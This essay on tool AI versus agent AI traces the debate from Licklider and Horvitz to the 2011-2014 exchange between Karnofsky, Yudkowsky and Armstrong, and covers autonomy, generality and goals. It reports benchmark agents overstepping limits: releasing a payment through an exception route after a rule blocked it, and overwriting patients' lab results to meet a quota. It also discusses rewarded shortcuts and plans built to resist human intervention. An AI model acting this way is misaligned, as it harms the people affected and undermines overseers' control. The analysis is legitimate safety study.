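# Tool AI and agent AI: whether productivity requires general intelligence or independent goals

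## What tools, agents and goals are, and the three questions at issue

Tool AI and agent AI are two ways of using artificial intelligence. Tool AI produces information, a plan or a draft, and a person decides whether to act on it. An agent takes the actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or paying bills. Researchers, companies and critics have long disagreed about which the economy needs. Some think people with good tools can get most of the gains they expect from AI. Others think the large gains come only when the person stops approving every step, and some of this second group add that the systems will have to match people across most kinds of work, or will end up with aims of their own.

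Part of the disagreement is over what the word "agent" means. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in a television interview that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, called this an error. Margaryan argued that an agent must act with forethought, intention and self-reflection, which current machines cannot do, so AI remains an advanced tool. The two could agree on everything a piece of software does and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

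### Terms

Computer scientists have never agreed on what an agent is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, including a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser (1997) required an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) required only that it meet its "design objectives". The difference between a system's own aims and the aims someone built it to serve recurs throughout the dispute over tool AI and agent AI.

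Companies also define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how customers use its products, adopts a simpler working definition, under which any AI system with tools for taking actions counts as an agent. "Tools" here means software the model can operate, such as a web browser or a payment system, and is unrelated to the term "tool AI". This definition makes it possible to count agents, but it doesn't specify how closely a person supervises their actions or whose aims those actions serve, so those need separate terms.

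Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving or choosing each step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade it by the user's role. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Anthropic adds that autonomy is a property of a deployment, not of a model. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user by default to approve each action, and switching approvals off makes the system more autonomous without changing the model.

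Generality is how wide a range of tasks a single system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that matches people across most cognitive work, is at the far end.

An assigned goal is an objective that a user or developer gives a system for a particular task, such as winning a game of chess. An independent goal is an outcome that a system pursues although nobody assigned it, or keeps pursuing against instructions. For example, a program that kept copying files after its owner told it to stop would have an independent goal. This definition depends on what the system does, not on whether it wants things the way people do.

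These properties come apart in products that already exist:

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Narrow: finds routes | Low: the driver decides whether to follow | Assigned: a good route to an address |
| Self-driving car, such as Waymo's | Narrow: drives | High: no human at the controls | Assigned: a safe trip to the passenger's destination |
| Chatbot, such as the first ChatGPT | Broad: text on almost any subject | Low: a person reads and uses the reply | Assigned: answer the message |
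| Coding agent, such as Claude Code | Broad: most work that involves code or files | Variable: the user sets it | Assigned: fix this bug, build this feature |

The route planner is an old favorite of the tool camp, because Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took it as his model of how general AI might work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put rough grades on some of the other systems, on scales from 0 to 5. They gave Waymo's car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, and the 2022 version of ChatGPT a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. The grades are the two writers' judgments and not measurements, but the ordering is hard to dispute: the car is more autonomous than the chatbot and much less general. (The physicist Anthony Aguirre has since proposed limits on AI built around a similar trio: autonomy, generality and capability.)

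How complex a goal is and who chose it are separate matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade "goal complexity", and the car scores a 4 because it must balance speed, safety and comfort over a long sequence of decisions, but the passenger still picks the destination. Only the top grade covers systems that generate goals without limit, and none of the systems they profiled reached it. The last column of the table therefore lists every goal as "assigned". None of the four systems has an independent goal by design, so if one appeared, it would be an unplanned result of training or use.

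### How training produces a language model

The chatbot and the coding agent both run on a language model, a large network whose connections have numerical strengths called weights. To train it, developers show the network an enormous number of passages and have it predict, at each point, which word fragment comes next. If the model gave the true next fragment a probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows large as *p* approaches zero. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of fragments. Predicting text well draws on many skills. Being able to add, for instance, helps the model predict the total at the bottom of an invoice. The model becomes general because it learns from whatever the text contains, picking up something about invoices, law, Portuguese and cooking without anyone selecting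 them as tasks.

This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting model can continue any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. A cheaper stage, post-training, corrects that, and reinforcement learning is a large part of it. The model produces an output, something scores it, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

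Pre-training rewards a model for matching existing text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results, which it may reach by a method that no person ever wrote down. For an agent, the score can depend on a chain of hundreds of actions. This training makes systems better at finishing long tasks, but it strengthens whatever raised the score, including shortcuts that the developer did not intend. Whether it can also leave a model with goals of its own is one of the disputed points.

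An agent also needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it programs to use and carries out the steps it chooses. A developer can therefore turn a chatbot into an agent without changing the model's weights.

### One firm's invoices, handled four ways

Suppose a firm receives invoices from several hundred suppliers. Someone must read each invoice, compare it with the purchase order, get the right signatures, pay it, and answer suppliers who ask where their money is. The firm could buy four different kinds of system for this work.

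The simplest is a narrow program that reads invoices. It extracts the supplier, amount and due date from a scanned page and puts them in a table for a clerk, which saves typing. The risk is that it misreads a figure, but the clerk has a chance to catch the error before the firm pays. Narrow software can also make the payments. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), a design for business software, splits the work of an accounts-payable department into narrow functions, including invoice capture, validation against purchase orders, duplicate detection and payment execution.

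A general assistant that drafts replies can handle a wider range of cases. For example, a supplier might write in Polish to say that a credit note from March should have reduced the April bill, and attach a contract. No one programmed for that letter, but a language model can read the thread and propose an answer, which the clerk edits and sends. The clerk's reading time still limits how many replies go out. A fluent draft may also contain an invented payment date, and a clerk who approves two hundred drafts a day may not be checking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

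An agent told to clear this month's batch can match, post and pay overnight, so one person's attention no longer limits the firm's throughput. But the agent's mistakes now affect actual payments. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 openly available models on 24 office, household and technical tasks, including invoice matching. The two best models completed 22 tasks, and three models completed none. On the 12 tasks that required changing a record or making a transaction, the researchers also had the system return an unclear reply to the agent's first attempt, as a bank's server might. The agents finished 70 of 180 runs with normal replies, but only 14 of 180 when the reply was unclear and the transaction had failed. In about three quarters of all runs with an unclear reply, the agent neither looked up what had happened nor successfully tried again. At the firm, that would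 mean marking a supplier as paid when the supplier had never received the money.

Another danger is that the agent finishes the batch when it should have stopped. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, while every human approver was away. Some runs added pressure to finish, through an instruction to see the job through and an automatic reminder to continue whenever the agent stopped early. This pressure raised violations from 32.2% to 43.6% of runs when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated the same rule in the request. In one case similar to the invoice example, a grant payment needed two signatures and had one. The agent tried to sign as an authorized colleague, but the payment tool rejected the attempt. The agent then stopped and reported the problem,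 but after a second reminder it released the money through an exception meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the rule in the request, the same model still followed it after six reminders.

These percentages do not predict how often a firm would see such violations, because every task set the rule against the goal, and rates under pressure ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models. In a sample of the violations that occurred only under pressure, the reason agents most often gave for overriding the rule was the user's own goal, in 83% of cases. The violations did not require an independent goal, since pursuing an assigned goal too hard with nobody watching was enough to produce them.

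An agent with a standing goal of cutting costs has no fixed batch of work to finish. It might notice that two departments buy the same paper at different prices, or ask a supplier for better terms, and find savings that no manager thought to request. It might also delay payments to small suppliers who can't risk complaining, or dispute valid invoices, since both reduce costs on paper. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such targets in 40 simulated jobs. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 patients in the database were eligible. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they qualified. Across the 12 models in the study's 2026 revision, the share of runs with serious misconduct ranged from zero for Anthropic's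 Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for nine models. Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 56.4% of runs even when the prompt mentioned the target without ordering the agent to reach it.

That evidence is indirect, because each job was a single task with a target attached, and no one has shown that the same rates would hold for an aim that runs for months. The zero rate also shows that a target does not always lead to misconduct. Some of the savings do not require an open-ended aim. The accounts-payable design described above, for example, has bounded functions for capturing early-payment discounts and timing payments to keep cash in hand.

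The cost-cutting aim is still an assigned goal because the firm set it. It is a borderline case, however, because the agent has to devise its own intermediate objectives and the task has no defined end. If the finance director called off a dispute with a supplier and the agent continued it, the goal would have become independent.

### Three questions

The dispute over tools and agents raises three questions about any kind of productive work. Does the work need generality, meaning a single system with a broad range of abilities? Does it need autonomy, meaning a system that acts without a person approving each step? Does it need a system with independent goals?

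In the invoice example, answering yes to one question doesn't settle the others. If only a broadly capable model can answer whatever suppliers write about, the work requires generality, but the clerk can still press "send". If the firm handles too many invoices for staff to check each one, the work requires autonomy, but a narrow matching program could do the posting. If the work requires both, the firm can run a general model unsupervised, and that agent can still take its objective from the firm and stop when the batch is clear. Writers on the subject often confuse these questions. A study in which a general chatbot makes office workers faster is evidence about generality, but it provides little evidence about whether people should stop overseeing the work. A company's profits from unsupervised agents don't show that the agents having goals of their own contributed anything.

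The properties may still be causally linked. Broad competence could tempt people to withdraw supervision, and heavy training on results could produce goals that nobody assigned. Each of these causal claims requires its own evidence.

"Need" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a task can't be done without autonomy, or that a firm can't compete without it. Invoice processing doesn't need autonomy in the first, strict sense, since clerks have approved payments for centuries, and the tool camp is easily right about this and a great deal of other work. Invoice processing might need autonomy in the competitive sense, if a rival that has dropped approvals can process the same invoices at half the cost with no more errors. In this sense, the answer depends on wages, error rates, the price of running models and who is liable for mistaken payments, and it can differ between trades.

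## 1960 to 1999: software that helps people and software that acts for them

In 1960 few people could have approved a computer's steps one at a time, because most users handed over a complete problem and came back later for the answer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) imagined directing a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and waits until next week for the computer to do 47 seconds of calculation. The battle is over by the time the printout arrives, and its 20 feet of numbers only suggest a tactic to simulate next.

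### Symbiosis and augmentation

Licklider wanted computers to take part in the thinking itself. In 1957 he kept a diary of what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the results to a common measure, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they required. Licklider admitted that one man's diary was a poor sample, but he hoped computers would take over this kind of preparation and leave the insight to people.

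He proposed a division of labor on that basis. People would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and judge results. They would also handle the rare situations that no programmer had foreseen, which he thought were together too common to ignore. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. Where the data allowed a formal analysis, it could also make a first evaluation of a proposed course of action.

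Licklider contrasted this partnership with the large military control systems of the 1950s. Engineers had tried to automate those systems fully and left human operators the tasks they could not automate. He wrote that the operators were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

He expected computers to outdo the human brain at most things eventually, and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He also said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". One of the founding texts of the tool tradition therefore defends tools only for an interim period.

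Licklider also wanted to change how people instruct computers. Programs of his day listed every step, but people who ask a colleague for help usually name a goal and leave the steps open. He hoped computers would learn to work out their own procedures for reaching stated goals. The partnership therefore already included assigned goals and a little autonomy for the computer.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, credited Licklider with the clearest general case for working with computers in this way, and extended it. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) argued that everyone who solves hard problems relies on language, physical tools, methods and training, and that a change in any of these can alter the rest. To show this, he wrote with a pencil tied to a brick. His writing was slower, larger and less precise, and he suggested that a civilization with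 only such pencils would have kept different records and developed different ideas. A computer might improve thinking as much as such pencils would have limited it.

His main illustration was an architect who designs a building on a screen with help from a computer "clerk". The clerk redraws the hillside when the architect tries out a layout, and when the architect worries about glare, it works out that one window will reflect onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design decision, but the computer does more than arithmetic. Engelbart separated the direct work on a problem from the "executive" work of planning, scheduling and keeping track, and expected computers to help with both. Later in the report, the clerk checks an argument for contradictions and points out weak statements.

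Researchers trying to build thinking machines judged a program by what it could do alone. One program proved theorems in plane geometry at about the speed of Brooklyn high school students. Engelbart proposed to judge the person and the computer together, by whether the pair solved problems faster or better than the person had before. The methods still overlapped. Engelbart wrote in *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness* (1962), a research plan he sent to the engineer Vannevar Bush, that work on artificial intelligence was perhaps the most useful guide for his own early efforts.

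Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first. They already worked with material that a machine could process, and their results were easy to test, since a program either runs correctly or doesn't. Better tools would also help them build the next tools faster. The same properties later helped developers of autonomous coding agents and made programming an early candidate for automation, because an automatic test can score a program during reinforcement learning just as it can check a programmer's work.

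Neither man had compared a person working with a computer against a computer working alone, so their claim that the partnership would do better was a forecast. In the early 1960s, that comparison was hardly possible outside narrow tasks such as geometry proofs.

### Shneiderman against Maes

By the 1990s ordinary people had computers on their desks, and researchers disagreed about how much of the work to hand over to the machines. Shneiderman and Maes debated this at conferences in January and March 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

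Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, every action is quick and reversible, and the result appears within a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as colored dots, which the user narrowed down with sliders for length, year or actor. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, built software agents, by which she meant programs that learn a user's preferences, take the initiative and keep running while the user does something else. One such agent, Letizia, tracked a person's web browsing and recommended pages that could be reached by links from the current one. Another, Kasbah, sold secondhand goods. A student could set an asking price of $12 for a U2 album, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months, and Kasbah would negotiate with buyers. Letizia only made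 suggestions, which puts it close to tool AI, while Kasbah acted on an assigned goal without the user having to approve each offer.

Maes's main argument was that anyone with too much to do must at some point delegate. She said that the web was too large, disorderly and changeable to lay out on a screen, that its new users had no training, and that people had ever more to keep track of. Shneiderman, who spoke first, had argued that designers made too little use of human vision. He wanted screens with thousands of items instead of 40 icons, and gave the example of a chart of 4,700 young offenders. Some unexpected lines on it had looked like a software bug, but turned out to be drug arrests made in one county on a single day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern. That argument is weaker now, because a current coding agent can search a table for patterns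 that nobody specified.

Maes accepted that users give up some control when they delegate. She compared it to leaving a car with a mechanic, saying she didn't care how the mechanic fixed it as long as the job was satisfactory and saved her time. But she thought users should be able to take back control whenever they wanted and should never feel out of control. Shneiderman argued that people who could see all the options and choose among them felt they had done the job themselves, and so were willing to take responsibility for the outcome.

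He based his case for predictability on cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped. Maes did not claim that agents could work in such settings. She expected it to be very hard to build an agent that was always right, so she chose jobs in which mistakes did little harm, such as recommending a web page.

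Shneiderman and Maes disagreed most about responsibility. Shneiderman argued that calling software intelligent and autonomous encourages people to blame the computer for failures, which he said are always caused by a programmer or an operator. Maes agreed that people should be responsible for the agents they use, but didn't think the problem was unique to agents.

By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on a good deal and had begun to compare how far each had changed position. Both wanted users to understand and control what the software did. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user might like. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software "below the table", as in a car engine that adjusts its own fuel mixture while the pedal behaves the same.

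Shneiderman and Maes disagreed partly because they designed for different uses. As Maes pointed out, Shneiderman mostly designed for professionals with well-organized data, while she designed for untrained people on the web. Neither reported a trial in which the same people did the same task with both kinds of software, although Shneiderman pleaded with the audience to run more studies. The debate also left open how minor a mistake has to be before software should act without asking.

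### When software should act

Two years later, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave a way to calculate the answer. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built one called LookOut, which read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting.

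There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gave each outcome a value and told the software to choose the option with the higher expected value. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *a* be the gain from acting rather than doing nothing when the user wants it, and *b* the loss from acting when the user doesn't. Acting then has an expected gain of *pa* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*b*. The gain is larger when

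*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose a correct action saves the user 5 minutes and a wrong one wastes 45. The threshold for acting is then a probability of 45 / (5 + 45), or 0.9, that the action is correct. At a probability of 0.95, acting saves 2.5 minutes on average. At 0.8, it loses 5 minutes on average.

The threshold depends on the situation. Interrupting someone who is concentrating does more harm, which raises *b* and the threshold. When the user is in a hurry, a missed chance to help does more harm, which raises *a* and lowers the threshold. An undo button also lowers the threshold. If it cuts the time needed to reverse a mistake from 45 minutes to 5, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

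Horvitz then added the option of asking the user, which replaces the single threshold with two. Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time and the user always answers correctly. The table shows the average minutes saved compared with doing nothing.

| Probability that the user wants the action | Act at once | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −40 | −0.5 | Do nothing |
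| 0.50 | −20 | 1.5 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0 | 3.5 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 3.75 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 4.5 | 3.95 | Act |

With these numbers, the software should do nothing below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and about 0.98, and act above that. The option to ask raises the threshold for acting without asking from 0.9 to about 0.98.

As a system becomes more accurate, more of its decisions cross the upper threshold, so the same rule lets it act without asking more often. If it takes 100 actions without asking, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, it makes about ten mistakes, which lose the user 450 minutes. Answering 100 questions would take only 100 minutes. At 0.99, it makes about one mistake, so answering the questions would still take 100 minutes but save only 45. The time that such human review takes later became central to the argument that competition favors agents.

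Even accurate software should sometimes ask for approval, because the threshold for acting without it also depends on the stakes. If a wrong action would lose the user 4,500 minutes (75 hours), the software should keep asking until its probability of being right passes about 0.9998. The probability it reports must also be accurate. With a threshold of 0.9, a system that reports 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time will act without asking and lose the user 5 minutes per action.

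The formula's probability *p* covers only whether the user wants the action, so an agent that understands the request but botches the payment needs a lower value for *a*, which raises the threshold. Horvitz also counted only harms and benefits to the user, so the loss to a supplier whom a firm's agent fails to pay counts only if someone adds it to *b*.

Horvitz's rule determines whether software should act on its own by weighing the estimated benefit and harm of each action. The software doesn't need general intelligence or goals of its own. LookOut had one narrow job, and the only goal in the formula is the user's.

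### Taking turns

After the user opened a message, LookOut waited for a time that depended on the message's length, because Horvitz had found that people wanted to read before accepting help. If the probability fell in the middle range, an animated character appeared and asked aloud whether to make an appointment. If the user said "sure" or "do it", the program filled in a calendar entry, read it back and disappeared, leaving the entry for the user to correct and save. If the user said "go away", the character nodded and vanished. If the user said nothing, it gave up after a while with an apologetic gesture.

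When LookOut couldn't identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish. If it missed a request, the user could start the program by clicking an icon. Horvitz reported timing data from several users but did not measure how much time LookOut saved them.

Other mixed-initiative programs took turns with the user on longer tasks. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a collection that includes essays by Horvitz and the computer scientist James Allen, opens with AIDE, a program that helped users explore data. It suggested next steps and followed the user's directions.

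Co-creative tools apply the same idea to making text, pictures or games. In Tanagra, a 2010 research tool for designing levels of platform games, the designer places a few platforms and the program fills in the rest of the level so that a player can finish it. When the designer moves a platform or changes the pacing, the program rebuilds the level around that change. In 2018, Gmail began suggesting endings to users' sentences in gray text. The user presses Tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to dismiss it. Photoshop's generative fill, released in 2023, offers several versions of a region that the user has selected and described.

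Horvitz's rule helps explain why such tools interrupt so often. If a suggested phrase saves four seconds when the writer wants it and takes one second to ignore otherwise, it is worth showing whenever the chance that the writer wants it exceeds 0.2. But the rule assumes that the user already has a goal that the software can estimate, and a designer halfway through a level may not. A layout that the designer rejects can still prompt a better one. Licklider had hoped for this kind of help with problems that people could not yet formulate, but its value is harder to measure in minutes than that of help with a calendar entry. Trials from 2023 onward have measured what people gain from some of these tools.

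## 2011 to 2014: the proposal to build general AI as a tool, and the first replies

The programs that Shneiderman, Maes and Horvitz wrote about did narrow jobs, and a mistake usually wasted a few minutes of the user's time. In 2011 the question of whether software should advise or act came up again, this time about machines that might outthink people at everything. It came up because donors kept asking the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute held that a superhuman AI would reshape the world to fit whatever objective it had, and would probably wipe out humanity unless someone first worked out how to give it a safe one. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky doubted that such a system had to pursue an objective.

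### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky first tried the idea out on Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. The record of their call and emails is Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. If a computer could calculate what would follow from different actions, Karnofsky asked, why couldn't it just report the results? His model was Google Maps. It proposes a route, the driver can insist on a different road, and the program doesn't drive the car. When Tallinn pressed him for details, Karnofsky wrote a few lines of code, which in simplified form are:

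```
goal = interpret(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = rate(outcome, goal)
report the action with the highest score
```

The data and the list of actions are fixed in advance. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. He expected programmers to develop those abilities by learning how people make predictions, then running the same method on faster hardware with more data.

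A year later, Karnofsky (2012) divided the program's work into two steps in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximize some quantity. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including side effects and alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers who can separate the two steps can choose which version to build. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

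Karnofsky argued that a tool AI might misinterpret a question and rank a bad plan first, but would have no reason to deceive anyone, because it isn't instructed to bring about any outcome. People could also inspect a plan before acting on it, and change their request. The institute instead hoped to prove that an objective was safe and then switch on an agent with that objective. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe under that approach above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof.

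He also wrote that the tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all software could run as a tool and usually did, and software kept overtaking people in new areas. Like the institute, he used AGI to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, which is a higher bar than matching them. He suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions before taking any.

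Karnofsky answered three objections in advance. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought such a program had to be an agent. He replied that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and deliver a new tool. Others said that a planner must collect data, which is a kind of action. He replied that the planner could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more, and that developers could drop particular human reviews once experience showed that the system worked as intended. The third objection was that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power. He replied that such a person would also ignore safety research, so the remedy was security.

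Karnofsky's answer about data collection makes his proposal less absolute than it first appears. His tool, like Licklider's partnership, could be a stage on the way to more autonomy, with each increase justified by testing.

Tallinn worried most that people could easily skip that testing. Anyone could attach a short "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best action and carried it out. His example was a loop that queried the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that turning a tool into an agent this way was "probably though not definitely" easy. He also agreed that a general tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its owner get whatever they wanted, so his claim of safety covered only the dangers from a machine's motives, not those from human motives.

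Tallinn also asked whether rival groups would feel pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed they would but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner of such a tool would probably win before any long competition began. The writer Gwern Branwen later made competition central to the case for agents.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, accepted that a planner that only gives advice might turn out to be the best design. But he objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012) that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a specification. Nobody knew how to write any of the functions in Karnofsky's program, and Yudkowsky argued that making them safe would take much the same expertise as making an agent safe.

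Yudkowsky began with the loop over all possible actions, which no general planner could run. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10^20 versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years. Google Maps doesn't examine every route either. A real planner takes shortcuts, so its advice depends on which plans are easy for it to find as well as on the goal. He also doubted that copying human prediction would be enough. People can now solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves only because researchers spent decades inventing a method and running it on a cluster of computers. A tool that improved on such results would have to do original research and write its own code.

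This is a good objection to the pseudocode, but it doesn't rule out tools. A program can search imperfectly, and even write and run code, while a person still decides what to do with the result. The objection does show that danger can also arise before the program reaches "report" or "execute." As Tallinn had pointed out, the calculation uses resources and can have side effects, so someone has to limit what the program may do while it works out an answer.

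In the comments, Karnofsky made the argument about the prediction step more precise by describing a tool based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The program would calculate AIXI's best course of action, print it in readable form and answer questions about it, but contain no instructions for carrying it out. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own input, a stream of ones and zeros, by combining the forecasts of a vast number of possible programs. Nobody can say which part of those programs represents a road or a disease, so a user couldn't give it a goal about the outside world, and it couldn't print a plan that a person could read. He added that this was true of AIXI but not of every design.

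Even a system with a readable model of the world would have to choose which consequences of a plan to mention. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A full list of consequences would be endless, and a short one is useful only if the system can tell which consequences people care about. Karnofsky answered that developers had solved this sort of problem many times. Google Maps doesn't "think" like a driver, yet its map shows the driver what the route involves. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in a Netflix contest to predict which films people would like, a blend of 107 algorithms whose recommendations are much harder to explain. Neither man had a test that would show whether general AI would be more like Google Maps or the Netflix entry.

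Some advice may be impossible for a person to check, however clearly the program presents it. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the true answer is a search through billions of positions. Yudkowsky also gave the example of a DNA sequence that supposedly produces a protein that cures cancer. People can't confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. But a laboratory could make the protein and test it on cells and animals, so people can sometimes check an answer without following the reasoning behind it. The objection is strongest for plans that can't be tried on a small scale, such as a reform of a country's banking system.

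Developers who don't want to take the system's answers on faith might score it on how well the user understands its advice. Yudkowsky argued that this creates a new problem, using an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will inevitably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that a patient who reads this will commit suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Scoring the final outcome instead would reward useful lies, and scoring the user's happiness would reward talking the user into taking drugs.

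The example works only against a system that chooses its words by their predicted effect on the reader. Karnofsky had specified a fixed printing routine that pursued no objective. His tool might rank suicide as the cheapest cure, but it would print "suicide", and the patient would reject it. In *Superintelligence 16* (2014), an online reading group's discussion, one participant sketched a similar tool. It would plan as if it could dictate what its users do, then express the plan by preset rules, without modeling how the advice would affect anyone. Yudkowsky thought a fixed routine might be too crude for general advice, because using language may require thinking about what the listener will understand. His objection therefore covers only some possible tools, but it applies to chatbots that developers train on which answers people prefer, since that training rewards an effect on the reader.

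Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's forecast. He said most software acts without asking for a person's approval. For example, a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People notice the software that consults them and overlook the rest. In his view, designers usually leave people out because human advice is too slow or expensive, or adds too little.

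That undermines Karnofsky's claim about what software usually does, but not his claim about what it can do. Yudkowsky's examples are also narrow systems with well-tested limits. Under Horvitz's rule, a new planner with influence over whole economies should ask for approval before acting, because it would be unproven and its errors could do great harm. The examples suggest that people will stop requiring approval once a system has proved reliable, but they don't show that the first general systems will act without it.

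### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, thought the summary was nearly the whole problem. In *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012), he imagined asking a tool to prevent human suffering and getting a long list of ways to kill everyone, with the good plans far down or missing. Seeing that list would be useful, since people could then refine the request. But a real plan would read more like "fund this laboratory, send this email", and people would depend on the tool's account of where those steps led.

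He also argued that a strong planner would favor plans that people wouldn't stop. A plan that people would abandon halfway won't reach the goal, so it scores badly, and the top of the list fills with plans that remain attractive until it is too late to reverse them. Unlike the cheap cure example, this argument applies even to a tool with a fixed printing routine, because accurately forecasting a plan's outcome requires predicting how people will react to its early steps.

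*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) further argued that, for a sufficiently capable AI, the best plan for almost any goal is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. When a user asks for the best plan within the available money, energy and staff, the best plans make the most effective use of the available resources, which include the AI itself. The plan might not openly state that it would make the tool an agent. It could have people copy the software into another system, or leave them consulting the tool constantly and doing whatever it advises.

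A manager at the firm with the invoices might ask a tool for the cheapest way to pay suppliers on time. A sensible answer would be to connect the tool to the payment system and stop reviewing each payment. The tool could give this advice without a hidden motive, and the manager might be right to take it.

One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not recommend creating an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that telling a program to suggest a plan and stop limits the program, but not the plan it suggests. He conceded that he had shown the effect only in a toy setting, and that working out how far it held for real systems would be a much longer project. A user could exclude plans that hand control to the AI, but someone would have to define "control" well enough to catch indirect ways of doing so. The argument gives good reason to expect tools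 to recommend more autonomy, but much less reason to expect them to hide the recommendation, which would require the scoring to reward concealment.

### Bostrom on oracles and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas a wider audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He distinguished four forms that a very capable AI might take, summarized in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. Bostrom defines a tool as a system not designed to behave in a goal-directed way.

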